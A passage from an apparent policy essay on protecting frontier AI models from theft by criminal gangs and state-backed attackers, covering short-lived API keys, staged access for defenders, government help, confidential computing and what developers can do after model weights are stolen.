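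These protections should also apply to contractors and other companies that hold copies of a model or can access it. The Discord group got into a vendor's system, and even the most elaborate building in the draft standard would not have prevented that.

**Keys and accounts.** An API key that expires after an hour would be worth very little on a criminal market. The key that the suspected ShinyHunters members used worked for three weeks, or about 500 hours. A one-hour limit would have cut that time by more than 99% if they had lost access to the victim's network. A hacker who still had access could keep collecting new keys. Spending limits and alerts would help in that case, because a small company that suddenly uses $100,000 of computing in a day has probably had a key stolen.

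Developers can stage access to a powerful new model by giving it to trusted defenders before everyone else. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. SC Media reports that OpenAI has also planned a programme with tiered access for trusted users. Delaying wider release would hinder a gang that buys accounts under false names, but it does not protect the model's weights.

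The hard part is deciding how many defenders should get access. Each additional company can fix its own software, but it brings more staff and contractors who might share their access. Leaving out small hospitals and local governments would limit the number of people with access, but ransomware gangs often attack these organisations. A developer could still help them without giving them a login by scanning their software itself and sending them the results.

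**Help from governments.** A developer that finds Tin Lantern in its network usually can't tell whether a state is helping the gang. An intelligence agency that has been listening to the gang's protectors might know, and could warn the developer to expect an OC4 attack. In return, the developer could give the agency the gang's prompts, logins and payment details.

Gekker and colleagues go further and argue that SL5 is impossible without government, because it needs secure sites and powers that companies lack. They suggest that the state should help pay for it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI asks governments to require both developers and the companies that host models to secure their systems. A legal requirement would also keep companies from waiting for each other to act, since a competitor could not save money by doing less.

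Government help has its own risks. The NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit, and a gang or a foreign intelligence service could steal secrets from a shared intelligence system. Customers abroad may not want an AI company to pass their data to American intelligence agencies, so the company should share evidence about particular attackers but not ordinary customers' prompts.

### When the weights are gone

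After a theft, the developer can cancel keys, dismiss any insider involved and repair its network, but neither these steps nor a government's threats of retaliation can recall a copied model.

Developers can't recall stolen model weights, so the closest substitute is protection that is in place before the theft. In *confidential computing*, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside an approved chip, so a thief who copies the files can't use them without the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach, but the technology isn't ready for the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that chip makers generally don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. New chips take years to design, so developers that want better ones by 2028 have to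 ask for them now.

If thieves get a usable copy of the model, the developer still has its own and can use it to find the same software flaws the thieves could find with theirs. It should give defenders as much access to the model as it safely can and tell them about the theft, even if that is embarrassing. If software makers fix a flaw in those first weeks, Tin Lantern and its protectors can then use it only against people who haven't installed the update.
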